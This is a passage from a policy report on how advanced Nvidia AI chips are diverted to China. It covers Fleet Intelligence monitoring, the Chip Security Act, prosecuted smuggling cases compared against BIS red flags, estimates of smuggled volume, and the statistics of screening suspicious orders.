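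The customer installs a small program on each server that reports the chips' power use, temperature, workload and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't change the chips' settings or turn them off. The service also checks once a day that the chips are genuine and that no one has tampered with their configuration. The chips sign a description of their own state, and Nvidia compares it with the expected values. This check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Nvidia's product description. The service can monitor the H100 and H200, which are older Hopper chips, but can't verify their identity this way.

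While Fleet Intelligence was optional, it could do little against smuggling. Operators could decline to use it, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia later required it for some customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the requirement first applied to cloud companies in Southeast Asia, which had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners and get preferred access to its chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI to use the software. These companies would use it to show BIS's auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

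According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not announced a starting date or explained how it will verify locations during an audit. The Fleet Intelligence dashboard groups servers by the site at which the customer enrolled them. If an audit relied on that grouping alone, it would not check whether the customer had reported the location correctly. Measuring network delays between the servers and several landmarks would test the reported location.

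Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. The company sells millions of data center chips a year, so this is a small share of those in use. The customers most likely to divert chips also have the most reason to buy through a reseller that doesn't enroll.

### Objections to built-in tracking

Nvidia has objected most strongly to a "kill switch", a function for disabling a chip remotely. In August 2025 it called a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It rejected the comparison with features that find a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those. A function that can disable thousands of AI servers would be a valuable target for hackers. But in a signal check, a chip only has to identify itself, so the objection applies less strongly.

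Other critics worry about customers' privacy and fear that location checks will lead to more intrusive controls. A delay measurement shows only a chip's identity and approximate distance. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each chip is used. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it sends, and according to Tom's Hardware, the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

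The Chinese government worries that tracking features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about such backdoors, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain any. Security specialists say that engineers can build location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data, according to TRT World. A published design and outside testing would support that claim better than the manufacturer's word, though Beijing may still prefer Chinese chips for other reasons.

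The industry has also questioned whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that no workable system exists, at least for its newer chips.

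### The Chip Security Act

Foster sponsors the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. It was not yet law in early December, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

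The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The word "mechanism" has a broad meaning here. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three acceptable kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips
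- signal checks through a trusted landmark server

ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the March version of the Chip Security Act does not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that companies can count existing security practices toward its requirements. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to finalize the rules for reporting unauthorized movements and changes of end user.

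This flexibility addresses some of the industry's objections, but the act's effect would then depend on what Commerce accepts. A cloud company with 50,000 chips in its own buildings can credibly certify that it still has them, while the same claim from a company that sells through three levels of resellers would have little credibility.

Supporters and opponents also disagree about kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the passage it quotes says only that nothing in the act requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to verify a license before they connect.

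### Conditions attached to licenses

BIS can also attach conditions to a license and penalize the holder for breaking them. In January 2026 it set conditions on sales to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before shipment. The buyer must have security procedures and customer checks that prevent unauthorized remote use, and may not use the chips for military purposes. The seller must also show that its shipments of a product to China, measured in computing power, are at most half of its shipments to American customers.

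These conditions address different risks. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and not a more powerful chip with a false label, but it can't determine who will use it. The volume limit caps the total number of chips whether or not the buyer is honest. The customer checks are the hardest condition to verify because they continue inside China, where BIS's officers need the government's cooperation to visit.

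Testing and customer checks add costs for the seller and buyer, and both governments have had doubts about the trade. China approved H200 purchases by three of its largest technology companies in January 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by the Washington Examiner. Lawmakers such as Warren oppose selling the chips to China under any conditions. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since said it no longer sells H200s under these licenses. The conditions still apply to chips it delivered earlier.

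Private companies can also set conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has told cloud providers to keep at least 51 percent of their computing services with customers outside China. That would keep Chinese customers below the majority share that matters for the headquarters test, but a large provider could still exceed the separate limit on remote computing. For example, a data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's condition, more than six times the amount that requires a license from BIS.

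## What the signs looked like in known diversion cases

Since the start of 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought at least eight cases over the suspected diversion of Nvidia's AI chips. From the court papers and press reports, we can compare the eleven red flags with real orders. A fair comparison has to leave out much of what investigators later found in bank records and seized phones, because the seller never saw it.

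Few of the accused have admitted guilt. A Houston businessman and his company have pleaded guilty, as have a contractor for the server maker Supermicro and a defendant in Los Angeles. Everything else below rests on charges, inquiries or press reports.

BIS published its list in May 2025, after most of these purchases. Some of the older cases will match the list because BIS drew it from cases like them. Sellers in 2023 had only the general flags in Supplement No. 3, although they could already see many of the facts behind the later flags.

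### Small American buyers

In four of the American cases, prosecutors say a small US company bought the chips and sent them abroad. The manufacturer needs no export license for a domestic sale and may never see the later shipping papers.

ALX Solutions, in El Monte, California, had three known employees and was founded in 2022, shortly after BIS introduced the chip controls. From August 2023 to July 2024 it bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro and declared end users in Singapore and Japan, according to Freifeld of Reuters. One 2023 invoice, for more than $28.4 million, named a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at its listed address, according to court papers described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*.

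The invoice is too large for 200 H100s alone. Another defendant allegedly paid about $280,000 for an eight-chip server. At that price, the invoice would cover roughly 100 servers, or 800 chips, so ALX must have bought other goods as well, or more H100s than the reported minimum.

The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments from ALX to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The recipients never paid ALX; the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024. In December 2024, US customs checked a falsely labeled shipment and found H100s and restricted gaming cards. Agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025.

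*Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national pleaded guilty in Los Angeles in January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison. The place, charge and value suggest that both reports concern one of the ALX defendants.

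Supermicro could have seen three warning signs in the ALX orders. ALX was less than a year old when the recorded purchases began (flag 1), and it apparently had no website, although a cloud business that called itself an ALX subsidiary did (flag 4). The missing Singapore customer nearly matches flag 8 (end users without premises of their own), and an address check would probably have shown that it was missing. Supermicro told the BBC that it was committed to complying with export controls and would cooperate with the authorities.

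#### The real estate company

Despite its name, Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners and two other men sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, the first containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the second containing 50 H200s. The group allegedly used false paperwork and fake contracts, and received more than $3.89 million from China.

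US attorney Greg Kehoe asked why a realty company would be "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Anyone who sold to Janford could have asked the same question. The mismatch fits the general flag in Supplement No. 3 about a buyer's line of business, though it isn't one of the eleven flags.

However, prosecutors allege that one of Janford's suppliers, Brian Raymond, took part in the scheme. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Raymond, who owned an electronics company in Huntsville, Alabama, received $2 million from Janford. If the allegation is true, he had no reason to act on a red flag. The companies that sold to Raymond would have seen a much more ordinary customer than Janford.

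Corvex, an AI cloud company that had planned to hire Raymond, told Fortune (2025) that it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn its offer. Nvidia said its controls extend to sales of older chips on secondary markets. The alleged export of 400 A100 chips, a model from 2020, suggests those controls have gaps.

#### Operation Gatekeeper

The clearest evidence comes from a Texas case, because the main defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on October 10, 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports more than 7,000 chips, which works out to about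 $23,000 each.

Hsu claimed to be reselling the chips to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. He and others falsified the shipping papers and sent the chips to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere. More than $50 million came from China, some of it through bank accounts in Southeast Asia. The US attorney called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in South Texas.

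In February 2025 BIS investigators in Atlanta seized a shipment of circuit boards carrying the chips because its papers misdescribed the contents. An undercover agent later watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. Prosecutors say the workers acted for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. They also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. They allege that Yuan recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and helped invent a story for the authorities. Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty by March 2026, according to The Wire China.

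The relabeling took place after the sale, so the original sellers could not have seen it, but they could have noticed that Hao Global had no visible means of paying for its orders. They could also have asked for a statement from the data centers supposedly going to run the machines. Seven thousand H100s in eight-chip servers need about 9 megawatts before cooling, and few sites could have confirmed that much spare capacity.

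#### The computer dealer

Earthmade Computer, Greg Lui's computer business in the City of Industry, California, looked more suited to the trade than Janford did. In an indictment filed in September 2026, prosecutors accuse Lui of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, with chips including A100s and H100s, to China in 2023 and 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the Chinese government as the recipient, while NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* mentions only buyers in China. The Los Angeles Times could not reach Lui for comment.

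Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers documents that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. One purchase order covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterward an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

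A manufacturer that looked only at Earthmade would have found little wrong beyond the size of its orders. The manufacturer would have had to contact the declared users itself to find more.

#### Who paid

All four cases involved money from an unexpected source, but none of the eleven flags concerns payment. The closest match in Supplement No. 3 is the flag for a customer that pays cash for an expensive product. A manufacturer that receives a transfer from a California company cannot see that the money came from Hong Kong the week before. The California company's bank can see the earlier transfer but may not know that the goods are restricted.

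Asking a small buyer how it is financing a large order can reveal who else is involved. If a three-person company with a $28.4 million invoice says the money is coming from its own customer, the seller can check that customer too.

### Buyers with real businesses

The larger alleged schemes mostly involve companies that would have passed a basic check. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to Supermicro over sales to a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls "Company-1". Company-1 is a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort, according to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said US officials suspected that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. Alibaba denies having received the chips.

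Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the $510 million worth left within three weeks in April and May 2025. The machines, often assembled in the United States, went first to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

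A well-known national company would not have raised the flags about home addresses, virtual offices or missing websites. Its electricity supply might have given it away. At an assumed $350,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 7,100 servers. With H100s they would need:

7,100 × 10.2 kW × 1.3 ≈ 94 MW

Servers with the newer B200 would need more power. If the seller had asked which data center had 94 megawatts free and Company-1 could not name one, that would have raised flag 10. Asking only whether the company had a data center would not have been enough.

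In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia, in a case involving the technology group Aperia. They later put the transactions at about $390 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the government was investigating whether the servers, from Dell and Supermicro, contained Nvidia chips barred from China. The men are accused of deceiving the suppliers, so the case does not depend on a breach of US export law.

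Prosecutors have since brought more charges. According to The Edge Singapore, they allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 three Aperia executives falsely told suppliers that one of the group's own companies would be the end user. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asustek of wrongdoing.

This lie is simple but hard for a seller to catch, because every field on the form is filled in, the customer and end user belong to the same group, and there is no unknown third company to look up. Flag 11 might have helped if the suppliers had treated Aperia as a cloud provider and asked about its users. A visit after delivery would have been a better test.

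#### Megaspeed

By early December 2026, no one had publicly charged Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company on Nvidia's no-sale list. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the company had split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products, and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

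If the report is right, several flags were visible. Megaspeed was formed in 2023, so it had no purchases from before October 2022, and its origins in a Chinese business should have led a seller to ask where its owners were headquartered (flag 5) and who would use its chips (flag 11). But those facts also fit a lawful business, since a company may leave its Chinese parent and then rent chips to Chinese customers within the rules. The flags justify investigating Megaspeed but cannot show that it diverted anything.

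### When the seller's own people take part

Red flags depend on someone at the seller wanting to notice them. The defendants in the Supermicro case include Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that the two told executives at Company-1 what to order. Liaw also pushed for larger orders that included B200s, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

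The third defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China.

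Workers used hair dryers to remove serial number labels from real servers and put the labels on dummy servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The inspection involved 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Reading the numbers stored in the chips would have revealed the swap.

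Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on November 2, 2026. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, told the Associated Press (*3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including Supermicro employees, over the sale of 130 servers with B300 chips to Chinese customers. They called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The case was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

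A longer list of red flags would do little against an insider who can explain each one away. A compliance officer with the power to block shipments helps more, but a board member may be able to bypass that officer, so a review by a second company is also valuable.

### An order that the chip maker questioned

A second company's review stopped one order. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors have charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with trying to obtain chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. One order was for 232 servers, for a total of $61,788,560. The chip maker, probably Nvidia, also had to vet the order, and its employees allegedly expressed suspicion. The hardware company put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment, according to CRN's *US Indicts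 Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

In April 2024, English allegedly returned to the same hardware company, asked it to export 500 H100s to another company in Thailand, and supplied a certification naming the new company as the end user. A screening program that checked only the end user could have treated this as an unrelated order, so records of refused orders need to name the people involved as well as the company.

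### The cases set against the flags

The table leaves out flags 1 and 2 because every buyer in these cases probably raised at least one of them, as most honest buyers do. Cases that have produced guilty pleas come first. The flags are a judgment based on the public facts, and prosecutors have not assigned them.

| Case | Legal status | Other signs a seller could have seen | Signs hidden from the seller |
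|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Two guilty pleas; two other defendants pleaded not guilty | No visible funds; flag 10 if the seller had asked about the data centers | Money from China, false shipping papers, new labels |
| ALX Solutions, California | Probably one guilty plea and sentence | Flag 4; flag 8 after an address check | Deliveries to freight forwarders, money from China and Hong Kong |
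| Supermicro and Company-1, Thailand | One guilty plea; one defendant pleaded not guilty; one fugitive | Flag 10 if the seller had compared the orders with the buyer's power supply | Repacking, dummy servers |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Charges | Line of business | Money from China, fake contracts |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Thailand | Charges | Enough to worry the chip maker's staff; the exact fact is unclear | The alleged plan to ship to China |
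| Earthmade Computer, California | Charges | None certain | Money from shipping companies, onward shipment |
| Aperia, Singapore | Charges | None certain; possibly flag 11 | The real end user |
| B300 servers, Taiwan | Charges | Unclear | The alleged role of insiders |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Inquiries, no charges | Flags 5 and 11 | Who used the chips, and where |

Only flags 1 and 2 appear in most of the cases. Flags 10 and 11 are the next most common, but they depend on a question that the seller may never have asked. For these two flags, the table can therefore show only where the question would have been worth asking.

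Flags 3 and 7 don't appear in any of these cases as prosecutors and reporters have described them. Nobody is known to have had servers sent to a flat or shared an office with a party on a restricted list. Either diverters avoid such obvious mistakes, or sellers turn those orders away before they become criminal cases. Flag 6, on unlikely consignees, fits the freight forwarders that received ALX's shipments, but those forwarders appeared in the export records only after Supermicro had made its sale.

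Flag 9 is missing for a different reason. The schemes depended on declaring users in the United States, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Japan, where no license was needed at the time. Under the November 2026 rule, most orders naming the same users would go to BIS before shipment, because exports to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand now generally need a license. A diverter can respond by naming an end user in Japan, as ALX did in some of its orders, or in the United States.

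Chips sold to American end users can be diverted even if the buyer hides nothing. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that advanced Nvidia chips had reached US-based companies with Chinese owners, and that some of those companies had leased or sold chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A seller that checked ownership would have found the Chinese owners, but a sale within the United States would not have needed an export license. The later transfer abroad may have needed one, depending on the date and the recipient.

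The Earthmade and Aperia cases come closest to having no specific red flag. Both companies appeared to be in a suitable business and named an end user who did not need a license. They allegedly lied about who that user was, and the seller in each case would have needed evidence from someone other than the buyer to check their claims.

### The cases nobody caught

Known diversion cases are the ones that investigators or reporters found, and visible signs make a case easier to find, so these cases probably overstate how often diversions leave such signs. As an invented example, suppose that half of 100 diversions leave signs that a seller could see. If investigators catch 30 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, they will catch 15 diversions with visible signs and two or three without. About 86 percent of the known cases would then have visible signs, compared with half of all diversions.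 Other figures would give a bias in the same direction, as long as visible signs help investigators.

Hindsight also makes red flags look more telling. Prosecutors collect the facts that point to guilt, so a company with no website looks suspicious in a complaint. Honest startups that also had no website don't appear there. These cases therefore cannot show how much more common a flag is among diverters than among other buyers.

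Some diversions are discovered only after the chips reach the restricted end user. TechInsights discovered the Sophgo case by taking apart a Huawei processor. In Malaysia, Chinese engineers used servers that never had to leave the data center, so customs had no smuggled shipment to find.

Sharetronic Data Technology is a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese tax invoices show it sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for about $92 million in May and June 2025. Any Nvidia chips the servers could have contained would have needed a US license for export to China. Bloomberg could not determine where Sharetronic got the servers, so it isn't known who first sold them or whether that seller had reason to be suspicious.

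## How much diversion screening can catch

Sellers rarely publish the orders they refuse, so nobody knows what share of attempted diversions their checks stop. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how many chips got through.

### How many chips have reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year.

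CNAS had no count to work from, so it simulated two smuggling routes many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China and ship them to China. In the other, a real cloud company acts as a front, buys in bulk from server makers, and sends part of each delivery to China. CNAS took rough values for the number of fronts and the size of their orders from known cases.

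As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and two dealers can list the same chips.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses two methods to estimate how many chips were diverted to China. It measures chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. On the export side, Epoch added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the volume each one sold, which gave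 a median of 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The export-side figure depends heavily on a guess about what share of diverted chips reporters and investigators have found. Epoch's median guess is about 25 percent, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest similar rates. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. For every 100,000 H100 equivalents discovered, the implied total is 1 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent.

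Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 89 percent of the alleged total. Megaspeed's share comes from the difference between the about 136,000 chips it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that it diverted nothing.

Epoch compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

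| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100 equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90 percent range for both years | No estimate | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch also drew on CNAS to calculate dealers' sales.

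Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is in the direction that smuggling would produce, because a smuggler has good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead China's, since selling these chips is legal in China. However, two countries' customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording where goods came from.

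Direct evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade records from 2023 to 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The findings prove that the trade exists but can't establish whether the total is closer to 300,000 chips or a million.

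### Nvidia's account

For years, Nvidia said there was no sign of diversion. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of it, although Singapore had already charged executives of one Nvidia customer with defrauding server suppliers. As late as October 2026, a spokesperson said that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion". Huang changed his position under oath on December 1, 2026, when he told House members that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. Two days later he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

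Nvidia had given several reasons for its denials. Huang pointed out that one of its newer systems weighs nearly two tonnes. That is too heavy for a suitcase, but freight companies move heavier things every day, and an eight-chip H100 server weighs only about 130 kilograms. Nvidia also said that the Biden administration had never given it usable information about diversion or identified a smuggled data center. If true, this is a fair complaint, since a company can't act on a warning without names, but it doesn't show that there was no diversion to find.

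Nvidia also argued that building data centers from smuggled products is "a losing proposition", as quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. A large cluster needs repairs and technical support, which an unauthorized owner can't easily get from Nvidia. But buyers in China have paid well above the normal price for smuggled chips, so they evidently expected the chips to be useful.

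Nvidia's claims about Megaspeed also changed. It first said that all the hardware was where it should be, then that it had identified "substantially" all of it. Huang later went further and said that Nvidia had counted every chip. In late November 2026 the Trump administration put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of diversion but presenting no evidence that any had occurred.

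Nvidia has a financial interest in a low estimate of chip diversion, but it has sales and service records that outside researchers lack. Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) says prosecutors are treating the company as a witness. Those records could therefore become public in court and narrow the range of estimates.

### What a flagged order is worth

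The smuggling estimates count chips that got past the checks. To measure how well screening works, researchers would also need to know how many diversions sellers stopped and how many honest orders they delayed. No company or agency has published those figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a seller receives 1,000 orders, of which 20 are diversions. Its red flags catch 80 percent of the diversions and wrongly mark 10 percent of the honest orders:

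- diversions flagged: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- honest orders flagged: 980 × 0.1 = 98
- share of flagged orders that are diversions: 16 ÷ 114 = 14 percent

About six in seven flagged buyers are honest, even though screening classifies the large majority of orders correctly. Honest orders outnumber diversions by so much that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among diversions. The four missed diversions are among the 886 orders that raised no flag.

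Changing one or two of the assumptions gives very different results:

| Diversions per 1,000 orders | Diversions caught | Honest orders wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share that are diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 10% | 114 | 14% |
| 20 | 95% | 10% | 117 | 16% |
| 20 | 80% | 2% | 36 | 45% |
| 20 | 95% | 60% | 607 | 3% |
| 5 | 80% | 10% | 104 | 4% |
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% |

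Catching 95 percent of diversions cuts the number missed from four to one but hardly changes the share of flagged orders that are real diversions. Reducing false alarms saves work and makes a flagged order more likely to be a real diversion, but the seller still misses four. If a seller treated every customer without purchases before October 2022 as suspicious, it might have to investigate more than half of its orders, as the fourth row shows.

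The true rate of diversion depends on who is buying. Epoch's median estimate of diversion equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, close to the 2 percent assumed here. That average includes the largest American cloud companies, which buy many chips and are unlikely to smuggle them. The rate could be much higher among new resellers in Southeast Asia, and a flag there would be stronger evidence of diversion.

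A flag only starts the seller's inquiry. Suppose a seller flags 16 of 20 diversions, along with 100 honest orders. If follow-up questions clear 90 of the honest orders and 4 of the diversions, the seller refuses the remaining 10 honest orders and 12 diversions. More than half of the refusals are then correct, but the seller has stopped only 60 percent of all diversions, down from the 80 percent it flagged. Each further check clears more honest buyers but also gives diverters another chance to pass.

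#### Large orders and second attempts

The number of chips stopped matters more than the number of orders stopped. Suppose 19 of the 20 diversions involve 100 chips each and the other involves 50,000. A seller that catches all but the largest has stopped 95 percent of the diversions but less than 4 percent of the chips. The two cases that dominate Epoch's count suggest the real trade may be similarly uneven. Sellers should therefore spend much more time checking a large order than a small one, even if both raise the same flags.

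Nor does a refusal end the matter, because the buyer can try another seller. If each of five sellers independently had an 80 percent chance of catching a given diverter, the chance that at least one would miss it is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

In practice, the sellers' results would not be independent, because they use the same list. A clumsy front may therefore fail with every seller, and a convincing one may succeed at the first attempt. But the calculation shows why a refused order is worth reporting to BIS.

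### Whether the list teaches diverters what to avoid

BIS publishes its red flags, so diverters can read them. A front company can rent a proper office, build a consistent website and name an end user with a real data center. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, cited an example of such adaptation in written testimony to a House committee in 2025. After receiving notice of an inspection, smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

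A better disguise does cost money, as supporters of published flags reply, but the cost seems small compared with the profit. One dealer in Epoch's data bought about 2,000 H100s for roughly $50 million and sold them for $103 million. Renting a hall with enough power for those chips would cost about $510,000 a month, assuming a monthly rate of $200 per kilowatt. Three months' rent on an empty hall would use up only 3 percent of the dealer's markup.

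Disguising a diversion still leaves evidence. Someone has to sign the lease for the data hall, answer the engineers' questions and explain the electricity bills, and each of these gives investigators a person or document to check. Arranging a hall also takes time, and the chips lose value in the meantime as newer ones come out.

Many diverters may not need such a disguise yet. Most of the Chinese dealers whose interviews CNAS reviewed said they used foreign shell companies and simple tricks such as labeling shipments as tea or toys. Publishing the list of red flags helps honest sellers notice these methods and tells diverters little they don't already know. BIS and sellers can still keep private details such as the order size that triggers an audit, the date of a visit and the names in earlier reports. An unannounced inspection would have made the serial-number trick much harder.

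### The seller's incentives

Companies that sell AI chips earn money from the orders they are supposed to question. C4ADS estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Most compliance officers would find it hard to stop sales to a customer that large, especially if their evidence was a doubtful ownership chart.

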